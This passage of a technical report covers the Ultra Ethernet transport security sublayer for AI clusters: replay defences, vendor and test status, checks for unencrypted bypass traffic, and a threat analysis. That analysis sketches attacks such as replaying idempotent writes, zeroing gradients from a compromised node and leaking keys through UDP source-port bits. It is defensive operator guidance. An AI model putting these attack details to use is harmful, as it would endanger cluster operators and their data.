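When TSS is on, the receiver therefore has to check the starting sequence number. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium defines two methods.

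With `RANDOM_1RTT_START`, the receiver chooses the starting number:

1. Endpoint 1 asks endpoint 2 to open a connection.
2. Endpoint 2 reserves a connection and replies with a random starting number.
3. Endpoint 1 sends its data, beginning with that number.

A recorded packet has the old starting number. The chance that endpoint 2 picks the same number again is about 1 in 4.3 billion, but the chance is higher if the attacker has recorded many suitable connections under the same key. The method adds one round trip. If that takes 10 microseconds, an 800-gigabit endpoint could have sent one megabyte in that time.

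`EXPECTED_0RTT_START` can avoid this delay. For the domain, each endpoint stores the starting number for its next outgoing connection and the lowest one it will accept from others. Both numbers are zero when the endpoint installs a new key.

| Event | Endpoint 1's next starting number | Lowest number endpoint 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both install a new key | 0 | 0 |
| Endpoint 1 opens a connection with number 0 | 0 | 0 |
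| The connection closes | 1 | 1 |
| An attacker replays the opening packet with number 0 | 1 | 1, so endpoint 2 rejects it |

When the connection closes, endpoint 2 sends the new minimum to endpoint 1 but not to endpoint 3. If endpoint 3 then tries to open its first connection to endpoint 2 with number 0, endpoint 2 rejects that attempt too and replies with a valid number, which delays endpoint 3 by one round trip. The method therefore saves the most time between endpoints that communicate repeatedly.

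A restart can undo this protection if endpoint 2 receives the same domain key again and resets its minimum to zero, because it will then accept old opening packets. In the consortium's threat model, a starting number is never reused under the same key. Endpoint 2 must therefore save the minimum across restarts, or the manager should rotate the key instead of only advancing the epoch.

Adapters with different methods can still communicate, but the extra attempts can waste a round trip's worth of traffic. The consortium recommends using one method throughout the network. The consortium's explanation of mixed networks appears to swap the names of the two methods, so operators who can't avoid mixing them should test connections in both directions.

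An attacker can also replay opening packets to use up connections, because the receiver reserves a connection for each one while it waits for a correct starting number. A timer limits this wait, and the endpoint reports an error after 1,024 timeouts by default. In version 1.0.3, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium added a setting, `Syn_Retx_Safety_Time`, to correct a problem with connections that close and reopen after an opening packet is lost. Adapters must adopt this correction to conform.

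### Closing a connection before its numbers repeat

As in RoCE, a long-lived connection would eventually repeat its sequence numbers, and a recorded packet could then take the place of a genuine one. UET's sequence numbers are longer than RoCE's, but at 24 million packets a second they would still repeat after about three minutes.

UET therefore closes an encrypted connection after 2^31 packets, half the available numbers. A connection carrying all the traffic of an 800-gigabit link reaches this limit in about 88 seconds. Before closing the connection, the endpoints finish the messages already in progress. With unordered delivery, new messages can move to another connection immediately, but with ordered delivery they must wait until the old connection closes.

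The setting that controls this, `Limit_PSN_Range`, is on by default. Turning it off to avoid these short interruptions allows packet sequence numbers to repeat under the same key.

### Protection in the four delivery modes

UET offers four ways to deliver packets, and only the two that use connections protect against replay:

| Delivery mode | How it works | Replay protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ordered (ROD) | Delivers every packet once and in order | Sequence numbers, secure starting numbers and forced closing |
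| Reliable unordered (RUD) | Delivers every packet once, in any order | The same |
| Reliable unordered for idempotent operations (RUDI) | Delivers every packet at least once | None in the transport |
| Unreliable unordered (UUD) | Makes one attempt without acknowledgement | None in the transport |

RUD is the default for large transfers, so most training traffic has replay protection. Programs that use UUD, such as those for system management, have to detect replayed messages themselves.

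RUDI is for operations that can be repeated without changing the result, such as writing the number 5 to the same place twice. The receiver therefore doesn't have to track duplicates or keep any connection state, which makes RUDI the most scalable mode. Hoefler and colleagues call it "tricky to use" and note that only the HPC profile, the feature set for scientific computing, includes it. Clusters that use only the two AI profiles therefore don't have to deal with it.

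### How a replayed write can change a result

Repeating a write is harmless only if the value hasn't changed in between. Suppose a weather simulation divides a map among several endpoints. At each step, endpoint 1 uses RUDI to write the temperature at its border into endpoint 2's memory.

| Step | Event | Value in endpoint 2's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Endpoint 1 writes 20.0, and an attacker records the packet | 20.0 |
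| 100 | Endpoint 2 uses the value | 20.0 |
| 101 | Endpoint 1 writes 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 101 | The attacker sends the recorded packet again | 20.0 |
| 101 | Endpoint 2 uses the value | 20.0, although it should be 21.5 |

The recorded packet has a valid tag, the right JobID and the right secure domain, so it passes all of endpoint 2's checks. The simulation continues with a wrong temperature and reports no error. The attacker can't read the packet or choose the value, but can choose when to send it. They don't need to know which packets use RUDI, since they can replay every packet and the endpoints will reject the others.

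A delayed duplicate can cause the same mistake without an attacker, so programs that use RUDI have to synchronize their processes between steps. Synchronization can't stop an attacker who keeps the packet and sends it later.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium suggests three remedies:

- **Add a nonce in the application.** This works only if the program checks the nonce before it uses the data. Since the adapter writes directly to memory, the program would need to receive the data in a temporary buffer first.
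- **Change keys more often.** This has to be a rotation of the domain key, because automatic rekeying still lets the receiver derive old packet keys. The attacker can replay a packet until the endpoints retire the key that protects it.
- **Disable RUDI.** The program can use RUD instead, at the cost of more state on the receiver.

Disabling RUDI is the safest choice when an attacker may have access to the network. Operators who need RUDI's scalability can limit it to data that the program verifies another way.

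### Rejecting packets from old epochs

TSS has one optional replay defence of its own, which works in every delivery mode. The receiver compares the epoch in each packet with the domain's current epoch and drops the packet if the difference exceeds a set limit. If the current epoch is 12 and the limit is 1, the receiver accepts packets from epochs 11 and 12 but rejects those from epoch 10.

If the domain manager advances the epoch every 10 seconds with these settings, an attacker can replay a RUDI write for 10 to 20 seconds, depending on when in the epoch the sender transmitted it. These settings would not prevent the attack on the weather simulation if the simulation's steps took less than a second. A permitted difference of 0 would reduce the replay time to at most 10 seconds, but receivers would also drop genuine packets that were in the network when the epoch changed or came from senders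 that had not yet switched.

Frequent epoch changes also use up the 65,536 available values. At one change every 10 seconds, they last about seven and a half days, but the manager should rotate the key after half that time. The consortium's comparison allows epoch numbers to wrap around, so the receiver would treat an epoch more than 32,768 behind the current one as a future epoch and accept the packet.

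This check also works poorly if the manager gives each sender its own epoch. The key database has only one current epoch for each domain, so a receiver could reject valid packets from a sender whose epoch is lower. An operator who wants to reject old packets should use one epoch for the whole domain, even though every member must then change epoch when one endpoint restarts.

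## Checking that a product or cluster uses the protection

An adapter can support Ultra Ethernet without TSS, and an adapter with TSS can still send a job's data unencrypted. Buyers therefore need evidence that a product implements TSS, and operators need to check that each job uses it.

### What vendors offer in late 2026

The specification makes TSS optional, although Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* describes security in Ultra Ethernet as "not an optional add‑on".

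According to BTW Media, AMD, Broadcom, Nokia and Keysight have Ultra Ethernet products or demonstrations, but nobody has published a comprehensive register of independent certifications or a count of large deployments. Neither AMD nor Broadcom appears to publish the key modes that its adapters support. A slide presentation by Broadcom (2026) includes its 800-gigabit Thor Ultra adapter and lists "UET TSS Group Keys" with MACsec and PSP as security options for AI networks. Broadcom labels the list illustrative, and it covers Ethernet networks in general, so it doesn't show that Thor Ultra supports TSS.

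Adapter makers can license TSS hardware instead of designing their own. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* is an encryption block, and its *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Complete Layer (UET-TSS-IP-369)* covers the whole sublayer. Rambus rates both at up to 1.6 terabits a second, twice the speed of an 800-gigabit link. Both are designs that a chip maker builds into an adapter, so an operator can't install them.

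| Item | Status | What it shows about TSS |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Pollara and Vulcano, Broadcom Thor Ultra, NVIDIA ConnectX-8 | Adapters that run MRC, a different transport (see below) | Nothing, because MRC does not use TSS |
| Rambus UET-TSS-IP-69 and UET-TSS-IP-369 | Designs that chip makers can license | Adapter makers can obtain TSS hardware |
| The consortium's reference code | Open source software | Vendors can check their keys and packets, but not their speed |
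| Switches that trim UET packets | Demonstrated in public | Nothing, because switches do not need TSS |

A buyer should ask for a written statement of the adapter model, firmware version, supported specification version and key modes. If the vendor promises TSS in a later firmware release, the buyer should treat TSS as an announced feature, even if the adapter has already shipped.

### What the compliance tests cover

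When the Ultra Ethernet Consortium released version 1.0, Meanor wrote that compliance programs were already in progress. So far, vendors mainly attest to their own compliance. The consortium gives them a matrix of the transport features each profile requires, but its transport checklist contains tests only for the packet delivery sublayer.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Test Bed Recommendations* (2025) does not yet include security tests for adapters, which it says will be "added in future". It also excludes interoperability, stress and performance tests. A vendor can therefore complete this checklist without testing TSS.

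VIAVI's *UEC Packet Delivery Sub-layer (PDS) Conformance Testing*, an August 2026 brochure, describes an automated commercial test suite that covers connections, acknowledgements, retransmission and trimming, but it too leaves out encryption.

Public demonstrations have concentrated on the lower layers:

- EANTC's *Ultra Ethernet Consortium (UEC)* describes a test event at which Arista and Keysight equipment demonstrated packet trimming. EANTC, a German test laboratory, notes that this was not a comprehensive interoperability test.
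- Signal Integrity Journal's *Keysight Advances AI Networking with Ultra Ethernet LLR and CBFC Interoperability Demonstration* reports a 2026 test with Broadcom at 800 gigabits a second. It covered retransmission and flow control on a single link.

Buyers who plan to mix adapters should therefore run their own encrypted test between every pair of models. Two adapters from one vendor can work together and still fail with every other vendor's, as the errors in the key derivation formula showed. The test should cover each key mode the cluster will use and include a key rotation. In cluster mode, it should also run long enough for the packet key to change.

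### Speed with encryption on

No vendor or research group appears to have published measured throughput or latency for UET with TSS enabled. Rambus' figure is a rating for a chip design, not a measurement between two machines.

In the closest published comparison, *RoCE BALBOA* tested AES encryption in a RoCE adapter's data path against encryption on a server processor and found a large advantage for the adapter. This supports putting encryption in the adapter, as TSS does, but the test did not include UET or its key derivation.

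Buyers can measure how much TSS slows a network by running the same test with TSS off and then on. The draft test procedures from the IETF (2026) cover UET networks under realistic training workloads. For large transfers, the TSS header and tag add about 0.7 percent to the data. If throughput falls by much more than that, the encryption hardware or the key derivation is probably slowing the adapter.

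The test should also measure the latency of small messages. In cluster mode, many endpoints should send to one receiver at the same time, because the receiver needs a different packet key for each sender. A test between two endpoints would not measure this overhead.

### MRC, the transport in some of the largest clusters

Instead of UET or plain RoCEv2, some of the largest AI clusters run the Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). The partners released MRC in May 2026 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

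*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that MRC runs in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters. OpenAI has used it to train models for ChatGPT and Codex. Converge Digest's *Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Redesigns Ethernet for 100,000-GPU AI Clusters* names two of the sites, Microsoft's Fairwater and Oracle's supercomputer in Abilene, Texas.

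MRC takes several ideas from UET, including sending one connection's packets over many paths and trimming packets at congested switches, but it extends RoCEv2 instead of replacing it. In *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*, Sohan and colleagues argue that an entirely new transport needs new hardware, new software and years of interoperability work before operators can deploy it at scale. They also describe RoCEv2 as the dominant open standard in production AI clusters.

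MRC did not adopt TSS. Sohan and colleagues list no encryption, integrity tag or key identifier among MRC's features and headers. Several of MRC's other features would make this gap more serious if an attacker could reach the network:

- **Every data packet contains the memory key and target address.** The receiver needs them to place packets that arrive out of order. In ordinary RoCE, only the first packet of a long write contains them, so an eavesdropper has to catch that packet. With MRC, any data packet will do.
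- **The receiver accepts a range of sequence numbers.** A RoCE receiver expects one particular number next. If an MRC receiver accepts any of 1,024 numbers, a blind guess is up to about 1,000 times as likely to succeed.
- **One control message can affect many connections.** An MRC endpoint can announce that one of its network ports has failed, and the receiver then avoids that port for all connections to the endpoint's address. A forged announcement could make the receiver avoid a working port.

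These risks follow from the published packet formats and may not have led to working attacks. The attacks in ReDMArk and NeVerMore targeted older adapters, and researchers would have to repeat them on MRC hardware to learn which still work.

An operator can add protection outside the transport. Rambus describes MACsec and IPsec as the traditional choices for RDMA. MACsec has the limits described earlier, but it fits MRC more easily than IPsec does, because each switch decrypts the packet and can then choose its path or trim it as usual.

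IPsec would hide the data from the switches, but it could interfere with MRC's other features. An IPsec receiver normally discards a packet without a valid tag, so it would discard trimmed packets instead of using them to request a retransmission. The receiver would also need a replay window wide enough for packets that take different paths and arrive far out of order. An operator would need to test IPsec and MRC together at full speed.

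OpenAI or Microsoft could encrypt training data with one of these outer layers, even though MRC itself has no encryption. But because MRC lacks it, a buyer can't infer TSS protection from the adapter model. AMD, for example, has Ultra Ethernet products or demonstrations and also contributed to MRC, as AMD's *From Innovation to Deployment Ready* (2026) describes. An operator first has to find out which transport a job uses.

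### How traffic can bypass TSS

Even on a UET network with TSS installed, some traffic may be unencrypted. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires adapters to run protected and unprotected services at the same time, and TSS has no port-wide state that turns on protection for all traffic. A program's security settings take effect when it opens a service. If the job launcher omits them for one service, that service can work normally without encryption.

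Each adapter port has two counters for unprotected UET packets:

- `outPPRxEncryptionBypassPkts` counts packets that the port sends without TSS. The "Rx" in the name is misleading.
- `inPPRxEncryptionBypassPkts` counts packets that the port receives without TSS.

A rising bypass count is not necessarily a problem, since the port may also carry a service that the operator deliberately left unprotected. The counters also don't identify the job, so if two jobs share a port, an administrator can't tell which of them sent the packets.

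The bypass counters cover only UET traffic, not RoCE, MRC or ordinary TCP. If a job's communication library can't open a UET service and switches to RoCE, the counters don't rise, even though the data may be unencrypted. A bypass count of zero is therefore reassuring only if the count of authenticated packets rises as expected.

### A procedure for checking a job

An administrator can check a job in six steps:

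1. List the services that the job opens and the SDI that each one should use. Training data, synchronization and storage may use different services.
2. Compare the settings on all the endpoints with the intended configuration.
3. Choose ports that carry no other jobs, and record their counters.
4. Transfer a known amount of data through each service, and read the counters again.
5. Capture some of the packets at a switch and inspect them.
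6. Disable the domain's key on one test endpoint and repeat the transfer, which should now fail.

These are the main settings for the second step:

| Setting | What to check |
|---|---|
| `kdfModes` | The supported key modes. Direct mode counts as 1, cluster as 2 and client-server as 4, so a value of 3 means direct and cluster |
| `kdf-mode` | The mode in use. All members of a job's domain should have the same one; in a client-server domain, clients use direct mode |
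| `Coff` | Where encryption begins. Over UDP, the most protective value is 6 without an SSI and 8 with one |
| `TxActiveAN`, `RxActiveAN` | The endpoint sends with the current key and no longer accepts the old one after a rotation |
| `invokeFatalTheshold` | The packet limit for the key. The specification misspells "threshold" here, which matters when searching a configuration |
| `authFailThreshold` | The number of failed integrity checks that stops the domain |
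| Service binding | Each protected service accepts only its own SDI |
| JobID | The job has its own number and not the fallback, 16,777,215 |

The specification requires the adapter to supply the counters to its management software but does not define a command for reading them. A vendor's tool may use different names for the counters, so the administrator may need a list that matches the vendor's names to those in the specification.

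The packet capture in step 5 provides evidence independent of the adapter's counters. It should come from a switch, because the adapter encrypts packets only after they leave the host's memory. A UDP destination port of 4793 indicates UET, while 4791 indicates RoCEv2 or MRC. In a TSS packet, the second, third and fourth bytes after the UDP header contain the SDI, so job A's packets should have `00 00 65` there, which is 101 in decimal.

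The test program can also fill its buffer with a repeated phrase. If the phrase is readable in the capture, the data is not encrypted. If the phrase is unreadable, the administrator still has to confirm the SDI, because the job could be using another domain's key.

Step 6 tests whether software silently falls back to unprotected traffic. The adapter must drop a protected packet that it can't encrypt, so a transfer that still succeeds must be using another service, transport or key. Administrators should run this step in a test domain because it interrupts communication.

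### Sample readings

The following readings are invented. Endpoint 1 of the example cluster writes 4.096 billion bytes to endpoint 2 in one million packets, each with 4,096 bytes of data. The program uses one service for the data and another for synchronization, and both should use SDI 101. An unprotected monitoring service on the same ports sends 40 packets during each run.

The table shows how much each counter rose:

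| Endpoint and counter | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint 1, `sdiXXOutAuthPkts` | 1,000,350 | 230 |
| Endpoint 1, `outPPRxEncryptionBypassPkts` | 40 | 1,000,160 |
| Endpoint 2, `sdiXXInAuthPkts` | 1,000,230 | 230 |
| Endpoint 2, `inPPRxEncryptionBypassPkts` | 40 | 1,000,040 |
| Endpoint 2, `sdiXXInAuthFailPkts` | 0 | 0 |

In run 1, endpoint 1 sent one million protected data packets and 230 synchronization packets, and resent 120 packets that the network had lost. Endpoint 2 authenticated every packet it received except the 40 monitoring packets. The administrator should expect these readings.

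In run 2, the launcher opened the data service on both endpoints without security settings. TSS protected only the 230 synchronization packets, and the million data packets bypassed it. The binding check could not detect the mistake because neither endpoint had a secure domain to enforce for the data service.

The program would report success in both runs. An administrator who checked only that the domain existed, that some packets passed authentication and that none failed would have approved run 2. To find the mistake, the administrator would have to compare the number of authenticated packets with the amount of data, or look at the bypass counters.

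Other readings suggest different causes:

| Reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Authenticated and bypass counts barely rise | The data uses another transport, another port or a direct link between accelerators |
| The authenticated count rises for a different SDI | The launcher assigned the wrong domain |
| `sdiXXInBindingFailurePkts` rises | Packets arrive under a domain that the receiving service does not accept |
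| An endpoint receives more unprotected packets than its known services explain | A misconfigured program or an attacker is sending them |

These checks cover only the run on which the administrator made them. A new launcher version or a restarted service could omit the settings again, so the operator should collect the counters continuously and alert on unexpected bypass traffic. The 64-bit counters would take thousands of years to wrap, so a falling value normally means that the adapter has restarted. The exception is the count of failed integrity checks, which a key rotation clears.

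### What the buyer still has to arrange

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium assumes in its threat model that hardware, firmware and software implement UET without errors. Attestation, endpoint authentication and key distribution are outside the standard, so the buyer has to get them from the adapter vendor, another supplier or the operator's own engineers.

**Endpoint attestation** lets the operator check that an adapter is genuine and runs the expected firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a mechanism for this on several NVIDIA adapters, including ConnectX-8. The mechanism uses SPDM, an industry protocol that lets a device prove its identity and report measurements of its firmware. The domain manager should require a successful check before it releases a key. Attestation alone does not show that TSS is on, since an adapter with the right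 firmware can still run unprotected services.

Buyers can also ask for an independent certificate for the encryption hardware, such as one from NIST's testing program, and check that it covers both AES-GCM and key derivation.

**Key distribution** needs a secure channel from the domain manager to each adapter. The buyer should ask whether the key stays encrypted until it reaches the adapter or passes through the host's memory unencrypted. The supplier should also demonstrate a key rotation at the planned cluster size, because a system that updates ten endpoints in a second may need much longer for 10,000.

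**The domain manager** needs protection because whoever controls it can admit endpoints and obtain keys. Its operator should limit administrative access, store keys in protected hardware where possible and log every membership change. The manager also needs a backup, because endpoints that reach their packet limit while it is unavailable must stop sending, even if the network and adapters still work. A trial should therefore include restarting the manager during a job and then rotating the key.

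## Which threats job-level keys stop and which they leave

TSS protects a job's packets from anyone outside the job's secure domain if the adapters, their configuration software and the key distribution all work correctly. It protects much less against attackers inside the domain. The judgements below assume the layout of the example cluster, where each training job has its own domain. They also assume that encryption begins right after the TSS header and that the adapters carry out every required check.

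### What the design trusts

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) describes TSS as a "zero trust" design. The term refers to the network. Endpoints don't rely on switches or cables to keep data secret or unchanged, but they do rely on other parts of the system:

| Component | Trusted? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and cables | No | Carry packets without holding any keys |
| Cryptographic part of the adapter | Yes | Stores keys, encrypts packets and checks tags |
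| Privileged part of the adapter and its kernel driver | Yes | Assigns JobIDs and security settings |
| Domain manager and key distribution | Yes, but the standard does not define them | Decide which endpoints receive a key |
| Ordinary programs | No | Send and receive data without seeing the keys |

With a group key, each endpoint has to trust these parts in every other member as well. In a job with 10,000 endpoints, each one relies on 9,999 other adapters to keep the shared key secret.

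The attacker in the consortium's threat model may be on the path between two endpoints or elsewhere in the network, for example at a port where a switch copies traffic for monitoring. They can insert, delete, copy and change packets at chosen moments. They can also run an ordinary program on the cluster and compare the data the program sends with the encrypted result.

| Threat | Treatment in the threat model |
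|---|---|
| Reading data or extracting keys from packets | In scope: encryption, unique nonces and a limit on packets per key |
| Changing a packet | In scope: the integrity tag |
| Inserting or replaying packets | In scope for the two delivery modes with connections, mostly left to the application in the other two |
| Removing packets | In scope: sequence numbers reveal the loss |
| Choosing data and studying its encrypted form | In scope: AES-GCM with 256-bit keys |
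| Using up a receiver's connections | In scope: a recommended limit for each sending endpoint |
| Learning from packet sizes, timing or readable headers | Out of scope |
| Changing priority or congestion marks | Out of scope |
| Compromising the trusted parts of an adapter or driver | Out of scope |
| Errors in the implementation | Out of scope |
| Admitting false endpoints or distributing keys insecurely | Out of scope |

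An operator still has to deal with the threats in the last five rows. Implementation errors are a particular concern because the attacks on RoCE depended partly on how real adapters behaved.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium says version 1.0.2 adds no technical requirements, and it lists no change to the threat model in its notes for version 1.0.3.

### Someone taps a cable or controls a switch

With TSS, someone who taps one of job A's cables can record its packets but can't read the training data, model weights or memory keys inside them. In RoCE, they could copy the numbers needed to overwrite memory. Forged packets fail TSS's integrity check, and the endpoints reject replayed packets unless the job uses a delivery mode without replay protection.

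An attacker who controls a switch can also redirect packets. The tag normally covers the destination address, so the attacker can't change the address unnoticed, but can send an unchanged packet to the wrong port. If endpoint 3 receives a packet meant for endpoint 2, it can decrypt the packet, because both endpoints hold job A's domain key. The adapter therefore has to compare the packet's destination with its own address after checking the tag, as the Ultra Ethernet Consortium expects receivers to do. This comparison is reliable only if the domain's authentication offset reaches back far enough to include the destination address.

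Encryption doesn't stop a hostile switch from dropping or delaying packets, and the switch can single out one job because the SDI is readable. The endpoints detect the loss and resend, but if the switch keeps dropping packets, the connection eventually fails. An operator can route around a bad switch once someone has identified it.

### A tenant in another job

A tenant whose processes run only on endpoints 7 to 10 has no access to job A's key, so it can't read job A's packets or send valid ones. On endpoints 5 and 6, which run both jobs, the adapter has the key but must prevent job B's programs from using it. Separate domains are most useful against this kind of attacker.

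The tenant can still compete for shared resources. TSS doesn't reserve bandwidth for a job, so heavy traffic from job B can slow job A wherever they share a link. To stop one sender from using up a receiver's connections, the consortium recommends a limit for each sending endpoint. On endpoint 5, such a limit would count both jobs together, so a program in job B could use it up and leave job A's processes there unable to open connections. An adapter maker could avoid this by also setting a limit for each job.

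Because UET runs over UDP, programs may also be able to bypass the sending adapter's checks. An ordinary program can usually send UDP packets to any port, including 4793. If the cluster network carries such packets, a program could write its own UET header with any JobID. A protected service would reject the packet because it has no valid tag, but an unprotected service might accept it. Operators should therefore block ordinary programs from sending to port 4793 on this network, either in the adapter or in a firewall that users can't change.

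### A compromised machine in the same training job

A machine in a training run needs access to some of the model and data, and how much it holds depends on how the software divides the work. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) includes an experiment with a 39-billion-parameter GPT model on 64 GPUs. One configuration divided the model's layers into four stages, split each stage among four GPUs and ran four copies of this arrangement. Each GPU therefore held about one sixteenth of the model, or about 2.4 billion parameters.

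An attacker who takes over a machine in such a job can copy the parameters stored there, whatever keys the network uses. With the domain key and a tap elsewhere in the network, the attacker could also read the intermediate results and gradients (the proposed changes to the weights) that other machines exchange. The tap is necessary because a switch normally sends a machine only the packets addressed to it. Some training methods also send the weights over the network at every step, so a tap could eventually reveal the whole model.

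Any program in the job can claim another process's rank, and an attacker with the domain key can also impersonate another endpoint, but this gives the attacker little additional access. Job A's buffers normally accept requests from any process with JobID 7001, so the compromised machine can already write to them under its own identity if it knows the memory keys. A false identity mainly helps it hide, get around per-sender limits, or interfere with a connection between two other endpoints.

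The attacker can also damage the training run without impersonating anyone. Suppose six endpoints add up their gradients, and the five uncompromised ones contribute 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2, for a sum of 12. If the sixth contributes −12, the total is 0 and the model learns nothing from that step. In a ring allreduce, the partial sums pass through the compromised machine, so the attacker can read them to choose what to subtract, or replace the sum. No choice of keys prevents this, so the training software would have to detect it, for example by comparing results or rejecting extreme values.

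### A compromised host with an intact adapter

TSS protects data only between adapters, so the data is unencrypted in a machine's memory before the adapter sends it and after it arrives. An attacker who controls the operating system can read it there, along with the model weights and any other data the job has loaded.

The attacker doesn't necessarily obtain the domain key. If the key arrived encrypted under a key that only the adapter holds, the host never sees it. The attacker can then make the adapter send false data but can't decrypt traffic recorded elsewhere in the network. The domain key may still be secret after the operator has removed the attacker and checked the machine. If the key arrived in raw form, the operator should assume that the attacker has a copy and should rotate the key.

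Protecting the data on the host takes other technology. Hoefler and colleagues suggest combining TSS with TDISP, a PCI Express protocol that lets a protected virtual machine verify a device and exchange data with it without exposing the data to the hypervisor. The host's processor and accelerators must also support this kind of protection. This combination would let a customer run a job on a cloud provider's machine without trusting all of the provider's software, but the customer would still have to trust the hardware.

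### A compromised adapter or domain manager

An adapter holds the keys for all its domains. An attacker who compromises the adapter on endpoint 5 could read any packets they can capture from either training job and impersonate any member of either job, even though the jobs have separate domains. The storage client key on endpoint 5 would expose that endpoint's storage traffic but not that of other clients.

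A malicious adapter can also leak a key without sending any suspicious messages. It can put pieces of the key in the 16-bit entropy value in the UDP source port, so 16 packets can carry a 256-bit key. Someone with a tap could collect the pieces, and the packets would still have valid tags. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium states that the protocol can't defend against an attacker in the trusted part of an endpoint, so the operator has to rely on firmware checks and a trustworthy supplier.

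A compromised domain manager is worse than a compromised adapter because it exposes every domain it runs, not just those of one adapter. It could also stop every job at once by giving different keys to different members.

An operator can reduce this risk by separating the manager's duties. During a rotation, the manager may send endpoints instructions for getting the new key instead of the key itself. A customer could therefore run the key server for its own job, while the operator's manager handles SDIs and epochs. The operator's manager could still disrupt the job, but it wouldn't have the key. The customer's key server would have to verify each adapter.

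### An attacker records traffic and steals the key later

A protocol has forward secrecy if someone who steals a long-term key can't use it to decrypt earlier traffic. TSS does not provide this within the life of a domain key. An attacker who records job A's packets on Monday and steals the domain key on Friday, while it is still in use, can decrypt Monday's packets. Cluster mode doesn't prevent this, even with automatic rekeying and new epochs, because anyone with the domain key can derive the earlier packet keys.

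Only a rotation of the domain key limits the damage, and the way the manager creates the new key matters. If it derives each key from the last one, for example with

K2 = KDF(K1, "next")

then someone who steals K2 can't work backwards to K1, so traffic from before the rotation remains secret. But someone who steals K1 can compute K2 and all later keys. A fresh random key protects the traffic on both sides of the rotation.

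Key rotation protects old traffic only if no copy of the old key remains. Version 1.0.1 of the Ultra Ethernet specification requires endpoints to disable the old key after the transition but does not require them to erase it. The key could stay in its slot until the next rotation overwrites it. With hourly rotation, an attacker who copied the key database could then decrypt up to two hours of recorded traffic. The operator should ask the vendor whether the adapter erases disabled keys and check the domain manager's backups for old keys.

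Key delivery can also undo the protection. If the manager encrypts every new domain key under one permanent key for each adapter, an attacker who records the deliveries and the job's traffic can later steal an adapter's permanent key and recover all the domain keys sent to it. Delivering the keys over TLS 1.3 in its usual form, or over IPsec with its standard key exchange, avoids this because both create temporary secrets for each session.

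Hourly key rotation limits what one stolen key reveals, but that hour of traffic may contain the job's most valuable data. An attacker who wants a model may need only a small part of it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which an 800-gigabit link can carry in 20 seconds. Recording the full hour could take up to 360 terabytes of storage in each direction.

Future quantum computers are a smaller worry for the packets themselves. The consortium notes that AES-GCM with a 256-bit key is consistent with CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's requirements for resisting quantum computers. The channel the manager uses to deliver keys may rely on other algorithms that such a computer could break, so it also needs to resist quantum attacks if the data must stay secret for many years.

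### What an observer learns from encrypted traffic

Even in the most protective configuration, an observer can see:

- the IP addresses, which show which endpoints communicate
- the SDI, which shows which of them belong to the same domain
- the length and timing of each packet
- the priority mark in the IP header, which can distinguish data from control messages
- the epoch and packet counter

The packet counter lets an observer on one link work out how much an endpoint sends in total. UET spreads packets over many paths, so the observer might see only 1 percent of what endpoint 1 sends, but each packet carries the endpoint's running count. If one packet has the number 5,000,000 and another, a second later, has 17,000,000, the endpoint has sent 12 million packets. At 4,096 bytes each, they contain about 49 gigabytes of data.

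Such totals can reveal the size of a model. In a ring allreduce among N endpoints, each one sends

2 × (N − 1) / N × the size of the result

If the observer counts 16 endpoints and each sends 15 gigabytes per training step, the result is 8 gigabytes. At two bytes per number, that suggests a model, or part of one, with about 4 billion parameters. A real job is harder to analyse because it mixes several kinds of exchange and overlaps them in time.

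Training traffic follows closely from the job's configuration. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* found that the way the software divides a GPT model determines which GPUs communicate, while the model's architecture determines how much they send. Both can be calculated without running the model. The paper uses this to predict traffic, but an attacker might calculate the traffic for many possible models and look for a match. The attacker would miss some of the traffic, since GPUs in one machine usually exchange data over direct links. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on network traffic from language model training, connects the same choices to data volumes and communication algorithms.

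More direct evidence comes from traffic between users and AI services. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) describes earlier attacks on encrypted traffic that reconstructed parts of a model's answers, inferred the topics of those answers or identified the model from the timing of its output. Many services send an answer piece by piece, and encryption leaves the length of each piece visible. The benchmark contains real encrypted traffic from direct conversations and from groups of cooperating agents. The researchers varied the wording of prompts, the set of possible models and the share of traffic visible to the observer.

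*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) examines AI agents, which can produce more varied traffic than a text conversation because they use tools and different kinds of data. These studies cover traffic outside the cluster, so they don't show how accurately a training job could be identified from UET packets. They are more relevant to the example cluster's inference service. If the server sends each piece of an answer to a tenant's front end in a separate packet, the packet lengths reveal the lengths of the pieces, because AES-GCM adds only a fixed number of bytes.

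Another tenant might learn something about a job without seeing any packets. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a spy program run on a machine with several GPUs connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between accelerators. The program monitored one link that the victim was also using, and a classifier inferred which application was running. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 50 recordings of each application, including molecular simulations and small neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits. NVLink is a different technology from Ultra Ethernet, and large training jobs may be harder to tell apart. Still, a tenant on a shared Ethernet link can also measure delays in its own traffic, and TSS does not hide them.

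The Ultra Ethernet Consortium leaves these attacks outside its threat model. The available defences reduce performance or need extra equipment. An inference service can pad its answers to a fixed length or send several pieces together. A training job could send dummy data so that its traffic looks constant, but this would use bandwidth that the accelerators need. MACsec can hide addresses, SDIs and counters from someone who taps a cable, but not from the switches. Operators who need to hide even a job's existence or size should give it a separate network.

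### Slowing a job with false congestion signals

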